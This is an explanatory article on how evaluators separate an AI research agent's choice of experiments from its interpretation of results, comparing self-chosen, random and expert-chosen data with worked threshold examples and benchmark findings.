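# Active versus passive data comparisons for measuring how well AI agents choose experiments

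## What the score of an experimenting agent leaves unclear

An experimenting agent is an AI system, now usually a large language model with access to tools, that gathers its own evidence before answering a question. Active versus passive data comparisons are tests meant to show how much of such an agent's success or failure comes from its choice of experiments and how much from its interpretation of the results. The evaluator has the agent work once with data from experiments it chose itself (active data) and once with the same amount of data from experiments that someone or something else chose (passive data), then compares the answers.

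An agent can answer wrongly because it ran uninformative experiments or because it drew the wrong conclusion from good ones, and its final score is the same either way. Most of the evidence on which of these happens, and when, comes from simulated worlds and dates from 2025 and 2026.

### The experimenting loop

Experimenting agents all follow roughly the same loop. The agent reads a description of the task, picks an experiment, sees the result and revises its beliefs. Then it either picks another experiment or stops and answers.

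*LUCA* (Gogleva, Charman and colleagues, 2026) includes a full record of one such session. The world is a simulated organism with 20 genes, which have invented names, and one component is stuck in an abnormal state. The agent, Claude Opus 4.6, could run up to 31 experiments. It first blocked genes in groups of five, found that blocking two of the four groups shifted the abnormal trait, and moved on to single genes. After 21 experiments it committed to the diagnosis that gene G012 was stuck high. It then proposed blocking G012, which returned every trait to its healthy range and earned full marks for the repair, but the diagnosis scored zero because the real fault was gene G018, stuck low.

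The two scores don't show whether those 21 experiments contained the evidence against G012. Finding out requires knowing how the organism would have behaved under each possible fault, which nobody knows in a real laboratory. *DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) cites an audit of agents' reasoning traces in eight scientific domains, in which the agents ignored evidence in 68% of traces. Such an audit can show that agents ignored evidence, but it can't identify the cause without the true answer.

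Evaluators therefore rely on hidden-truth worlds, which are simulated systems whose true rule the evaluator knows and the agent must discover by experiment. *BoxingGym* (Gandhi, Li and colleagues, 2025) builds its worlds from hidden parameters and a simulator that returns an outcome for any experiment the agent designs. Each run of an experiment draws one outcome from the simulator and takes no laboratory time. Designers often also give the variables meaningless names so that the agent cannot answer from memory.

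An agent's selection policy is the rule, explicit or not, by which it picks its next experiment. Inference is the step from the collected data to a stated answer, such as a law, a causal graph or a prediction. The budget limits how much the agent may experiment, and evaluators measure it in runs, samples or prices. For instance, *Unsatz* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) describes a benchmark in which each type of experiment has its own price, while fitting a model to the results costs nothing.

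An arm is one condition of a comparison. In the self-chosen arm, the agent picks its own experiments. In the random arm, the same agent receives the results of experiments drawn at random from a stated distribution. In the expert arm, it receives the results of experiments picked by a person who knows how to identify the answer, or by a procedure that can identify it. In the replay arm, a learner receives the exact experiments and results that another learner produced. DiscoverPhysics, where agents work out the laws of motion of strange simulated universes, has a self-chosen arm, in which the agent places its own test particles, and a random arm, in which the simulator places them at random. In both arms the agent sees the trajectories and proposes laws, so Wiemann and colleagues attribute any gap between them to the choice of experiments.

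Simulation makes these arms practical. An evaluator can restart an agent with no memory of the earlier session and give it different data from the same world, whereas a human scientist cannot forget the first set of results. The simulator can also supply results for experiments that no agent ever ran. *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause* (Gogleva, Charman and colleagues, 2026) used both possibilities on organisms from LUCA, simulating every possible fault under every permitted intervention and giving the same experimental records to seven different models. Two sessions of one agent will still differ because language models sample their outputs at random, so evaluators have to compare averages over many sessions.

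### A threshold among sixteen positions

A much smaller world can show how much the selection policy can matter. A threshold is equally likely to lie in any of 16 positions, numbered 1 to 16. Each of the 15 possible experiments tests whether the threshold lies above a different cut point between neighbouring positions. The agent can run up to four experiments, and the results contain no errors. An agent that guessed without running any experiments would be right one time in 16, or about 6%.

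A sensible agent halves the range each time. Suppose the threshold is at position 11:

| Experiment | Result | Positions left |
|---|---|---|
| Above 8? | Yes | 9 to 16 |
| Above 12? | No | 9 to 12 |
| Above 10? | Yes | 11 and 12 |
| Above 11? | No | 11 |

Halving questions reduce the possible positions from 16 to 8, 4, 2 and then 1, wherever the threshold lies. Four of them therefore always find the threshold, and the agent scores 100%.

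If the four cut points are drawn at random with replacement, the same cut can come up twice. With draws of 3, 7, 7 and 12, for example, the second 7 adds no information, and the three different cuts divide the positions into four blocks: 1 to 3, 4 to 7, 8 to 12, and 13 to 16. When the threshold is at 11, the results show only that it lies in the block from 8 to 12, so even perfect inference leaves a guess among five positions.

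Such an agent's overall chance of a correct answer depends only on how many different cuts it makes. The threshold falls in a block of length L with probability L/16, and a guess inside that block is right with probability 1/L, so each block contributes 1/16 to the chance of a correct answer, whatever its length. There is one more block than there are different cuts, so an agent that makes k different cuts is right with probability (k + 1)/16.

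The probability that a single draw misses a given cut point is 14/15, and the probability that all four draws miss it is (14/15)⁴, or about 0.759. The probability that it is drawn at least once is therefore 0.241. With 15 cut points, this gives an average of 3.62 different cuts and 4.62 blocks, and 4.62/16 is about 29%.

Repeated draws account for only a small part of the loss, since four different cuts fixed in advance would still reach just 5/16, or 31%. Both agents reason flawlessly in this example, so the whole difference of 71 percentage points (later called the selection gain) comes from which questions they asked.

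Castro, Kalish and colleagues gave 33 students much the same problem in *Human Active Learning* (2008). The students saw pictures of "alien eggs" that ranged from spiky to smooth, and had to find the shape at which the hatchlings changed from snakes to birds. Some saw randomly chosen eggs, some chose their own, and some watched an algorithm choose. The task suited this comparison because its theory was already known. Without noise, asking about the midpoint of the remaining range halves the error with each question, while with random questions the error shrinks only in inverse proportion to their number.

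The threshold example also favors learners that choose their questions. Hanneke's *Activized Learning* (2011) treats thresholds as a standard example of exponential savings, but it also reviews simple learning problems in which, in the worst case, a learner that picks its questions does no better than one that takes them at random. On such problems, an agent with an excellent selection policy can score little better than one that chooses at random.

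### Two agents, one score

Suppose two agents each score 29% on the threshold task. Agent A always halves the remaining range, so its results always leave only one possible position. But it interprets those results badly, naming the right position in 29 sessions out of 100 and a position the results have ruled out in the other 71. Agent B chooses its cuts at random and then reasons perfectly from the results. The table gives the four combinations.

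| | Perfect inference | Agent A's inference |
|---|---|---|
| Halving cuts | 100% | 29% |
| Random cuts | 29% | 8% |

Teaching B to halve raises its score to 100%, but the same lesson does not help A, which already halves. A needs help with reading, which would not help B. A developer who sees only the 29% cannot tell which of the two kinds of help an agent needs.

Real agents resemble both. The seven models that Gogleva and colleagues tested on simulated organisms are closer to A. Where experiments could separate the true fault from a rival explanation, 91% of sessions included at least one such experiment before the agent committed to a diagnosis, but diagnosis accuracy in those sessions was 0.30. The resemblance to A is imperfect because these agents chose separating experiments only slightly more often than random selection would have, and their experiment budget was large enough for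 them to get the evidence anyway.

The earlier LUCA experiments include a starker case. Sometimes the fault is an external signal that never switches off, which can look just like a gene stuck high. One test tells them apart: switch the signal on and see whether anything changes. Gogleva and colleagues found that agents ran this test in 36 of the 56 sessions where a signal was to blame. One session of the 56 earned any credit for its diagnosis, and that was half credit. (The team has since fixed faults in the environment that affect some of its published results, so the exact counts may move.)

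The closest match to agent B is in *Causal Discovery Bench* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026), where agents buy observations and interventions to find which variables directly cause an outcome. Doing this properly requires controlled experiments, which change one candidate variable while holding the others fixed. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 received a ready-made set of controlled experiments, it named exactly the right causes in 14 of 15 worlds. When it had to design its own experiments, it rarely ran a controlled one. Across 3,779 episodes with 13 models, experimental design accounted for 94.5% of the errors that the researchers could attribute to either design or inference.

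That last figure probably overstates how well the models interpret evidence. Liu and colleagues attribute each error to the earliest step that failed, and an agent that never tests a candidate has no evidence about it to misread, so poor choices of experiment can hide poor interpretation. The 14 of 15 result is more direct evidence, though it covers one model and 15 worlds.

Other benchmarks find a mixture of failures in collecting data and failures in using it. In Unsatz, agents must write down the equations of an unfamiliar system. Ji and colleagues took 490 failed investigations and fitted the true equations, with their coefficients left open, to the data each agent had collected. In 268 of them the fitted equations passed the hidden tests, so the data were good enough and the agent had missed the structure. This test of the data is lenient, because data that suffice to fit a known equation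 may not suffice to discover it. *TwinLab-Bench* (2026) tests agents in simulated twins of real laboratories. It examines 11 decisions that Claude Opus 5.5 had planned in full but still lost marks on. In 9 of them the agent ran the planned experiment and lost the marks in drawing conclusions or writing the report.

*Autonomous Science Bench* (2026) divides failure a little differently, with one pass mark for discovery and another for learning. Of 129 unsuccessful trials, 29 missed only the discovery mark, 34 missed only the learning mark, and 66 missed both. So a developer cannot assume that failures have a common cause, even within one benchmark.

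### What to repair, and what to trust

Liu and colleagues also tried to improve their agents. A budget 125 times larger raised the share of worlds in which the agent identified exactly the right causes from 17% to 78%. But the agent ran a controlled experiment in only 15% of episodes at the largest budget, and in none at smaller budgets, so it was testing more candidates in the same poor way. Adding a toolbox for checking causal conclusions made no difference, presumably because the agent had no sound conclusions to check.

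Two simpler measures addressed the actual fault. Capping how much data an agent could buy at once raised the share of exact answers from 21% to 64%, and the share of episodes with a controlled experiment from 22% to 73%. When given a written five-step procedure, three models that had never run a controlled experiment ran between 2.7 and 4.5 per episode. They were still less accurate than GPT-6 Astra, which ran such experiments unprompted and got every world right.

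None of this would help the models that misdiagnosed organisms when they already had the decisive result. Gogleva and colleagues gave the models two candidate faults and a full experimental record, and the models picked the right fault in 51% to 74% of cases. When the researchers also supplied the predicted result of every experiment under each fault, accuracy rose to between 88% and 100%. The models had been failing to work out these predictions themselves, and a larger budget would not fix that.

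The distinction matters more outside the simulator. In open-ended research there is no answer key, so people have to judge from the experimental record how far to rely on a conclusion. Agent A's mistakes can be corrected without new experiments, because the log contains the answer and a colleague or a second model can reread it. But they are easy to miss, since a reviewer who checks whether A ran the right experiments will find that it did. Agent B's log doesn't contain enough information to determine the answer. B can at best report that several positions remain possible, and narrowing them down requires more experiments.

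A good score can also mislead, because an agent can name the right causes without the evidence to justify its answer. In one of the comparisons by Liu and colleagues, the two weakest models gathered enough evidence to settle only 2% and 5% of the candidate causes, yet they named exactly the right set in 13% and 33% of worlds.

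## Comparing self-chosen, random and expert-chosen data

Evaluators can write an agent's score for a fixed budget as S(selection policy, inference). In the threshold world, for example, S(halving, perfect) is 100% and S(random, perfect) is 29%.

### Gain and headroom

When the same agent interprets the data from the self-chosen, random and expert arms, its scores give three quantities:

- Selection gain = S(self, agent) − S(random, agent)
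- Headroom left = S(expert, agent) − S(self, agent)
- Share of headroom captured = [S(self, agent) − S(random, agent)] / [S(expert, agent) − S(random, agent)]

An agent scores 40% with random data, 55% with data it chose itself and 70% with data an expert chose. Its selection gain is 15 points and it has 15 points of headroom left, so it has captured half of the possible gain. This share is 0 when the agent's own data helps it no more than random data does, and 1 when it helps as much as the expert's.

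Chosen experiments can also do worse than random ones, as in studies cited in *ATLAS* (Éltető, Stachenfeld and colleagues, 2026). This can happen when none of the models a learner is considering is close to the truth, because the learner then keeps testing in the narrow region where those models disagree.

In *Model Discovery Agent*, Murphy (2026) varies each part of S separately. The Model Discovery Agent fits competing models to its data and picks the experiment for which their predictions differ most. Murphy isolates the choice of experiments by having the same language model predict the outcomes of new experiments from either data it chose itself or data the agent chose. Murphy isolates inference by giving several inference methods the same recordings from a simulated neuron. In one world, a method that modelled the neuron's random fluctuations had a prediction error of 0.38, while a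 simpler method that ignored them had an error of 7.41. Both used the same ten recordings, so none of that difference came from the choice of experiments.

### Running the comparison

The evaluator first fixes the worlds and their seeds, the numbers that start the simulator's random-number generator. Reusing a seed recreates the same world, so every arm faces the same problems and the evaluator can compare scores within each world. This helps because worlds often differ in difficulty by more than the arms differ in score. For example, *Active Causal Discovery Benchmark* (Deb, Shah and Krishnan, 2026) uses eight seeds at each of six difficulty levels and gives every agent the same 48 worlds.

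Next, the evaluator collects the data for each arm. The random arm needs several draws per world because a single draw can be lucky or unlucky. In the threshold world, a perfect reader has a 13% chance of answering correctly if the four random cuts all coincide, and a 31% chance if they all differ.

The data should reach the agent in the same form in every arm. In Castro and colleagues' egg experiment, students who chose their own eggs scrolled through the shapes with a mouse wheel. To match this, students who received random eggs watched an animation that morphed each shape into the next. A language model's own results appear one at a time, among its notes on why it wanted them, while random results could be delivered as a single table without notes. If the agent then does better with its own data, the layout may be the reason. Delivering the random results one at a time removes part of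 this difference in presentation.

Finally, the evaluator asks for the same answer in every arm and scores it the same way. Éltető and colleagues do this strictly in testing ATLAS, a system that tries to work out how a simulated learner makes decisions by choosing which of the learner's actions to reward and when. After the experiments, they fit the same range of small neural networks to every dataset, however it was chosen, and score the best network.

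### An agent that misreads its record

Selection gain sounds like a measure of how well an agent chooses, but it also depends on how well the agent reads. Suppose an agent in the threshold world always halves the range correctly. When it goes back over its record to write the answer, however, it misreads the record in half of its sessions and guesses among all 16 positions. A guess is right 6.25% of the time, so its scores are:

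- Self-chosen data: ½ × 100% + ½ × 6.25% = 53%
- Random data: ½ × 28.9% + ½ × 6.25% = 18%

The gain is 36 points before rounding. An agent that asked the same questions and always read its record correctly would gain 71. Guesses add the same amount to both scores, so they don't affect the gain. An agent that reads its record correctly in a fraction r of sessions therefore gains r × 71 points.

The table adds two agents that choose less well. Both halve the range three times and then repeat a question in the fourth experiment, which leaves two possible positions. The expert in the last arm always halves the range.

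| Agent | Self-chosen | Random | Expert | Gain (points) | Share captured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four halvings, perfect reading | 100% | 29% | 100% | 71 | 100% |
| Four halvings, misreads half the time | 53% | 18% | 53% | 36 | 100% |
| Three halvings, perfect reading | 50% | 29% | 100% | 21 | 30% |
| Three halvings, misreads half the time | 28% | 18% | 53% | 11 | 30% |

The share of headroom captured is the better measure of how well the agents choose here, because it is the same for both agents, which ask the same questions. Misreading the data shrinks the numerator and denominator by the same proportion.

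That only works if the agent misreads every kind of data equally often, and it may not. An agent might find its own experiments easier to interpret than random ones because it planned them. If the four-halvings agent always read its own data correctly but misread random data half the time, its gain would be 82 points. Eleven of those points would come from the difference in reading accuracy, but the formula would count all 82 as selection.

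A gain near zero is even harder to interpret, because the agent may have chosen no better than chance, or it may have chosen well and been unable to use what it found. An agent that reads its record correctly in one session out of ten gains only 7 points from flawless halving, and that gap would need about 170 sessions per arm to reach twice its standard error. If the agent never reads its record correctly, all three arms score 6%, so the gain is zero and the share is undefined, since it is zero divided by zero.

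This floor effect is a problem for weak models. Saha, Dipta and colleagues (2026), in *New Evidence, Same Choice*, asked six open vision-language models which measurement they needed to answer a question about a sliding block, a bouncing object or a mass on a spring. The researchers had planned to require 75% accuracy from one of the models when it received every physical property as a number, but none of the six reached that level. When the researchers supplied a measurement that settled the question, the best model answered correctly 34.6% of the time. When models infer this poorly, a comparison between self-chosen and random measurements could easily find no gain even if the models chose well.

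Sometimes the scoring rule creates the floor. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) had models read biological results and state the probability that a hypothesis was true. Given one true and one false hypothesis, Claude Opus 5 would rate the true one higher about 75% of the time, and GPT-5.6 Sol about 74%, so both got some information from the evidence. But their probabilities were so badly calibrated that neither had a significantly better Brier score (the average squared error of a forecast) than a forecaster that always answered 50%. An evaluator who compared arms by Brier score alone could miss a gain that a ranking measure would detect.

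Scores near the maximum cause the opposite problem, because they leave little room to measure improvement. In one set of tasks in *ACED-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of how agents gather and use causal evidence, random choice and other simple policies scored between 0.07 and 0.13 on one measure. An active-learning procedure aimed at the question scored 0.96, and the best agent scored 0.94. The measure could clearly show that the agent beat chance, but an agent that chose much better could have scored only 0.06 higher.

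One remedy is to compare the number of experiments needed to reach the same score. In the threshold world, halving always succeeds with four cuts, while a perfect reader needs 43 random cuts to be right 95% of the time. Éltető and colleagues report as their main result that ATLAS needed between a fifth and a tenth as many experiments as random selection. In *LLM-AutoSciLab* (2026), the strongest rival systems that chose their own experiments needed 2.3 to 4.6 times as many to match the paper's agent. Such a ratio measures choice alone only if the systems being compared use the same inference method, as they do in the ATLAS comparison.

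### Choosing the random comparator

A score for random experiments is hard to interpret unless the evaluator states what the experiments were drawn from. The 29% for random cuts assumes that every draw is one of the 15 useful cut points. Suppose the control panel instead had 99 settings, 84 of them outside the range where the threshold could be. A perfect reader given four random draws from all 99 would score about 10%. The halving agent's gain over random would then rise from 71 to 90 points, even though its choices were the same.

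A description of a random design has to cover how both the types of experiment and their settings are chosen. If a menu offers one kind of passive observation and six kinds of intervention, a uniform draw over types will produce mostly interventions, while a draw that matches the agent's own mix may not. Ji and colleagues specify both parts for Unsatz, where the random design picks types of experiment within its budget and draws their settings uniformly. In ATLAS's random experiments, a separate coin flip determines whether each action would earn a reward on each trial.

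Another baseline is a program that submits a random answer without looking at any data. In the threshold world it scores 6%, while a perfect reader of random data scores 29%. The perfect halving agent's 100% therefore consists of 6 points from guessing, 23 from having some data, and 71 from having well-chosen data.

The guessing floor can be high when the score gives partial credit. In the benchmark by Deb and colleagues, agents draw a graph of which variables cause which and earn credit for each correct arrow. A program that was given only the number of variables and drew random arrows scored 23.6%. GPT-5.4, which was given data and could run its own interventions, scored 22.9%. The floor is high because the true graphs are dense, so random arrows often match real ones. Deb and colleagues found that the floor is roughly ρ/(1 + 2ρ), where ρ is the fraction of variable pairs that an arrow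 connects. With sparser graphs, the floor fell to 16.9%.

An evaluator who doesn't know how a random submission scores might take 22.9% as a sign of modest skill. The evaluator also needs the random arm, because an agent may score far above guessing just by having data, even if it has no skill in choosing it.

A model that follows a fixed habit can also appear to choose measurements skillfully. Half of Saha and colleagues' questions needed no further measurement, so a model that always declined to measure would have made the right decision 50% of the time. The best of the six models, when answering directly, did so 49.5% of the time. Saha and colleagues exposed such habits by pairing questions so that the right decision differed within each pair. With direct answers, no model got both decisions right in more than 0.3% of the pairs that differed only in the image.

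### Choosing the expert comparator

The meaning of the headroom depends on whether the expert knows the truth. The algorithm that picked eggs for some of the students was not given the location of the boundary. It used only the answers so far, as a very good student could have done. But the procedure behind Unsatz's calibration design has access to the true equations when it chooses its experiments.

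A variant of the threshold world shows how much this can matter. One of 16 positions is "hot", and each experiment tests a single position. The best strategy with four tests is to try four different positions. The agent then finds the hot one with probability 4/16. If it doesn't, it guesses among the remaining 12, which adds 1/16, so its total chance of identifying the hot position is 31%. Four random tests with replacement give 29%, because they sometimes repeat a position.

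An expert that knows the truth tests the hot position immediately, so a perfect reader of its data scores 100%. An agent that chooses as well as possible without knowing the truth captures 3% of the headroom measured against this expert, but all of the headroom measured against an expert that doesn't know the truth either. No agent that had to find the answer for itself could have captured the other 97%.

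Experts who don't know the truth can fail to choose the best experiments. Éltető and colleagues took their expert experiments from the research literature, where a common design lets the reward for each action drift over time. On one of their two simulated learners, ATLAS recovered the correct structure in all eight runs after 100 experiments, while the expert design never did so reliably, even with 1,000. In such a case, the share captured would be above 100%, which would reflect the expert's weakness more than the agent's skill.

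An expert's experiments may also suit one kind of inference better than another. The Model Discovery Agent chooses experiments to distinguish between the models it is considering. If a language model uses the same results to compare different explanations, the data may do little to distinguish between them. For a fair measure of headroom, the expert should choose experiments that the agent under test can use.

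### When random data are good enough

The threshold and hot-position worlds have the same number of possible answers and the same budget, but the best possible selection policy gains 71 points in the threshold world and only 2 in the hot-position world. Those 2 points come entirely from not repeating a test. A comparison in the hot-position world therefore has almost no power to detect skill at choosing tests, however many agents an evaluator runs.

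Active-learning theory, which studies how many labelled examples a learner needs when it can choose them, shows the same contrast. Dasgupta's *Coarse sample complexity bounds for active learning* starts with a noiseless threshold on a line. To get the error rate below ε, a learner needs on the order of 1/ε random labels. If it chooses which points to label, it needs exponentially fewer, only about log(1/ε), because each label can halve the interval that could contain the threshold. An error of 1% takes roughly 100 random labels or 7 chosen ones, and an error of 0.01% takes roughly 10,000 random labels or 14 chosen ones.

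Dasgupta then changes the rule slightly, so that points are positive only inside some interval. If the interval is tiny, the learner has to find it before halving can help. When the line is divided into 100 equal slices and only one is positive, for example, the learner must test about half the slices to have an even chance of finding it, so choosing the tests barely helps. But if the interval covers a quarter of the line, a few random tests will hit it, and the learner can then locate each edge by halving. The value of choosing can therefore vary widely between worlds of the same kind, and averaging the gain over all of them can hide this variation.

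These pessimistic results arise partly because the learner is required to know when it has succeeded. If the hot-position world might contain no hot position, an agent that answers "none" by default could be right immediately, but it would need 16 tests to be sure. *Activized Learning* describes how the negative results disappear when the learner has to find a good answer but doesn't have to verify it. For a broad class of noise-free problems, a learner that chooses its examples can then always do better than one that doesn't, provided the required error is small enough. Most agent benchmarks score only the final answer, so this more hopeful theory applies to them, but it doesn't guarantee a gain large enough to see at the evaluator's budget.

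Noise also reduces the value of choosing. Castro and colleagues varied how often an egg hatched the wrong animal, from never to 40% of the time. Students who chose their own eggs did clearly better than those who saw random ones when there was little noise, but at 40% the two groups did about equally well. By the standard formula from information theory, an answer that is wrong 40% of the time carries at most 3% of the information in a reliable one, so all 45 eggs in a session together carried less information than one and a half reliable answers. Even an ideal questioner could not have learned much from them, so the similar results are poor evidence that the students had stopped choosing well. *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) notes more generally that exponential savings from choosing data typically appear only with fairly simple families of rules and favorable noise.

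A large budget has the same effect for a different reason: random data eventually contain everything the agent needs. With 43 cuts in the threshold world, choosing experiments perfectly can add at most 5 points for an agent that reads the data perfectly. Something similar may hold in Unsatz. Ji and colleagues fitted the true equations to random experiments, as they had to the agents' own data, and the fits passed the hidden tests in 27 of 40 deterministic worlds. Better experiments could therefore have helped an investigator who already had the right equations in at most the other 13.

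In ordinary machine learning, choosing which examples to label often improves results only slightly. Werner, Schmidt-Thieme and Yalavarthi (2025), in *The Role of Active Learning in Modern Machine Learning*, found gains of 1% to 4% over random sampling when labels were scarce. Training methods that made better use of the same labels improved results by up to 60% with random sampling. Choosing examples still helped when added to strong training methods.

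Before testing any agent, an evaluator can look for worlds where the comparison has no power to detect how well an agent chooses experiments. The evaluator runs the strongest available inference procedure on random data and on data from an expert that does not know the truth, then compares the scores. If the scores are close, either choosing well makes little difference in that world at that budget or the expert chooses poorly, and the evaluator can try a smaller budget or replace the world. If the scores are far apart but the agent under test scores the same on both datasets, the agent's inference is probably the obstacle, and its selection gain will be a poor measure of how well it chooses.

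## Keeping the budgets equal

Two arms can have ten experiments each and still have unequal budgets. One arm's experiments may cost more or use larger samples, or the agent may have more time to think about them. Any of these differences can change the selection gain even if the agent chooses no better.

### What else can differ

| Difference between arms | Effect on the selection gain | Remedy |
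|---|---|---|
| Price | Too high if the agent buys dearer, more informative experiments | Give every arm the same money |
| Samples per experiment | Too high if the agent can request larger samples | Fix the sample size or cap the total |
| Kinds of result | Too high if only the agent can intervene | Draw random experiments from the same menu |
| Starting data | Too high if only the self-chosen arm has them; too low if they leave little to learn | Give every arm the same data and score those data alone |
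| Turns | Too high if random data arrive all at once, with no turns to think in between; too low if experimenting uses up turns needed for analysis | Deliver results at the same pace and reserve turns for the answer |
| Reasoning tokens | Too high if planning also helps the agent interpret results; too low if it uses up a shared allowance | Set a separate allowance for the answer |
| Context length | Too low if a long session pushes early results out of the agent's memory | Have a new session answer from a standard record |
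| Freedom to stop | Too high or too low, depending on how much data the passive arm gets | Compare whole score-against-budget curves |

Experiments that differ in price often also differ in sample size and in the kind of result they give. *DrugTargetWorld* (Margolis, Schmiedmayer and colleagues, 2026) simulates medical databases in which agents look for the proteins that drive a heart disease. Agents can buy two types of experiment. A cell perturbation costs $150,000, uses a sample of 120, adds measurement noise and covers only the first visit. A knockdown costs $400,000, uses a sample of 800, adds no noise and covers five years.

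Suppose an agent buys only knockdowns while the random arm draws the two types equally often. With equal numbers of experiments, the agent gets better data but spends about 45% more. Giving both arms the same budget corrects this, but the gain then includes the agent's skill at judging which type is worth its price. The evaluator can exclude that skill by using the agent's mix of types in the random arm and randomizing only the proteins.

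Whether an agent gets observational or interventional data can matter more than which variables it targets. One statistical algorithm tested by Deb and colleagues scored 13.6% for its causal arrows when it had only observations, and 42.7% when it could also intervene on the variables with the most unresolved arrows. The 29-point difference combines the value of intervening at all with the value of choosing where to intervene. Separating the two would require an arm with random interventions.

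The prompt can also give one arm more starting information than another. *LLM-IDEA* (Shetty and Braga-Neto, 2026) tested agents on an invented law of motion in which each body has a hidden charge. The agents worked out that the bodies had a hidden property in all eight runs with data from several systems, and in one of eight runs with a single system. But the prompt for the several-system runs also said that such a property existed. The runs also shared a memory of advice, and one run began with the hint "Includes per-body properties in model." Shetty and Braga-Neto acknowledge both problems. An evaluator can avoid them by using the same prompt in every arm and clearing the memory between runs.

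Limits on turns and context affect the self-chosen arm most, because choosing experiments uses both. Margolis and colleagues doubled their turn limit from 15 to 30 after most pilot episodes ran out of turns. When a session filled 70% of the model's context window, their software replaced the older turns with a summary of at most 1,024 tokens. This happened in 62 of 540 episodes, and if the summary left out a result, the agent could appear to have failed to use it.

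Agents with equal experiment budgets can still have very different computing costs. In *Autonomous Science Bench*, every agent ordered the same number of measurements, but the total model cost over 18 trials ranged from $6.91 for GPT-5.6 Luna to $190.22 for GPT-6 Astra. Luna succeeded in 28% of trials and Astra in 72%. A single model can also use different amounts of reasoning in the two arms of a comparison, so evaluators should report how much it uses in each.

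### Matching model calls

Shetty and Braga-Neto tried to equalize computation when they compared a council of five cooperating agents with a single agent. Their study compared team designs and had no random-data arm, but it shows how hard it can be to match budgets. They scored each run on a four-step ladder of discoveries, from the basic force law up to the law governing the hidden charge.

At first, the council and the single agent each had 20 minutes per run. The council reached step 3 in all eight of its runs, and the single agent reached step 1 in all eight of its own. However, the council made 92 to 169 model calls per run and the single agent only 10 to 14. Shetty and Braga-Neto therefore repeated the comparison with the same cap on calls for both.

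| Cap on calls | Council | Single agent |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | Step 1 in all 8 runs | Step 1 in all 8 runs |
| 40 | Step 3 or higher in 5 of 8 runs | Step 1 in all 8 runs |
| 130 (unfinished) | Step 3 in all 4 valid runs | No valid runs |

The teams tied at 15 calls, but that gave each council member only about three, too few to finish a deliberation, so the tie doesn't show that the teams were equally good. At 40 calls, the council regained part of its advantage, so its extra calls did not explain the whole gap. With a cap of 130, four of the five single-agent runs hit a spending limit after 109 to 125 calls, so they didn't count. Matching calls had not equalized cost, since the council reached the cap without hitting that limit, presumably because its calls were cheaper.

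The council's advantage also depended on a questionable pass mark, a problem that equal budgets can't fix. To pass one step, a team had to propose a correction to the force law whose exponent was close to the true one. When Shetty and Braga-Neto instead fitted each proposed correction to held-out data, both teams passed that step and the gap disappeared.

### When the agent decides when to stop

Agents often stop before they have used their whole budget, like the LUCA agent that committed to a diagnosis after 21 of its 31 experiments. If the random arm then gets all 31, it has more data and the selection gain will be too low. Giving each passive run exactly as many experiments as its active partner used unfairly favors the active agent instead, because agents tend to stop in response to what they have just seen.

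For example, suppose an agent in the world with one hot position among 16 tests positions in random order without repeats, and stops when it finds the hot one or has run eight tests. It finds the hot position with probability 8/16, and guessing when it hasn't found it adds 1/16, so it scores 56%. A passive learner that receives eight different random tests also scores 56%. The true selection gain is zero, because both learners' tests are chosen at random.

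The agent uses 6.25 tests on average. A passive learner with t different tests is right with probability (t + 1)/16, so passive runs matched to the agent's run lengths average 7.25/16, or 45%. The comparison shows a gain of 11 points even though the agent chose its tests at random. This happens because the agent's short runs ended early when they succeeded, while a passive learner given only one or two random tests will usually fail.

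Forcing both arms to use the full eight tests removes this bias. *Autonomous Science Bench* fixes the number of rounds and the size of each batch, and all 180 trials completed every round. But an agent that already knows the answer must then keep running experiments, so the evaluator can't measure whether it can tell when to stop. To measure that skill, the evaluator can let both learners stop early, revealing random results to the passive learner one at a time. In the hot-position world, both learners would then score 56% with an average of 6.25 tests.

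A curve of score against budget is more informative than any single comparison. After each experiment, the evaluator asks for the agent's best current answer, preferably in a copy of the session so that the question doesn't affect later choices. If a run stops early, its final answer counts at every later budget. In the hot-position example, the two curves coincide, correctly showing no gain at any budget. Dropping finished runs from the average would distort the curve. After seven tests, the average over all runs is 50%, but the runs still going would score only 11% because the successful ones have finished.

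Curves also show when agents made good choices. In a biosensor campaign in *Autonomous Science Bench*, the successful trials had a hit rate of about 70% among the designs chosen in the first of three rounds. The unsuccessful trials reached that rate only in the last round, too late to collect the 21 hits they needed from 30 measurements. The final totals alone would not show that the agents in those trials had learned to choose well by the end.

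Sometimes the software ends an episode before the agent means to stop. Margolis and colleagues invited agents to submit a provisional answer and revise it later, but any readable submission ended the episode. In 16 episodes, the agent requested an experiment in the same turn as its submission and never saw the result, although the experiment still counted against its budget. An evaluator should exclude these experiments when judging how well the agent interprets its data.

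### How tight the budget should be

Budget tightness is how closely the budget matches what a good design needs. This table shows how it affects the selection gain in the threshold world with 16 positions, using two learners that both interpret their results perfectly.

| Experiments allowed | Halving | Random cuts | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13% | 13% | 0 |
| 2 | 25% | 18% | 7 |
| 3 | 50% | 24% | 26 |
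| 4 | 100% | 29% | 71 |
| 8 | 100% | 46% | 54 |
| 16 | 100% | 69% | 31 |
| 32 | 100% | 90% | 10 |

The gain from choosing experiments is largest with a budget of four, exactly the number needed to find the answer when each experiment halves the remaining possibilities. With fewer experiments, even the best chooser usually fails, and with many more, random cuts do nearly as well.

Deb and colleagues directly control how tight the budget is. For each world, they calculate the smallest set of interventions that would settle every causal arrow left open by perfect observational data, then allow agents that number or one or two more. But a tight budget tests how well agents choose experiments only if they use it. The language models with statistical tools rarely intervened, yet they scored 100% for efficiency because any agent that uses no more than the minimum number of interventions gets full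 marks. Evaluators should therefore report how many experiments agents ran.

*Autonomous Science Bench* instead adjusts the pass marks to fit the budget, which covers at most 11% of the available designs. It sets the marks so that a reference strategy passes, while each strategy that ignores its results fails on at least 90% of the data splits tried. This makes good choices easy to detect, but it also means the campaigns favor agents that adapt, so a large advantage over random selection in them may not carry over to experimental science in general.

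In DrugTargetWorld, a larger budget did not detectably change the scores of the best agents. Margolis and colleagues gave nine models budgets of $0, $450,000 and $2 million in each of 20 worlds. On average, Opus 5 scored 0.13 points out of 100 higher with $2 million than with no experiments, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.07 points higher.

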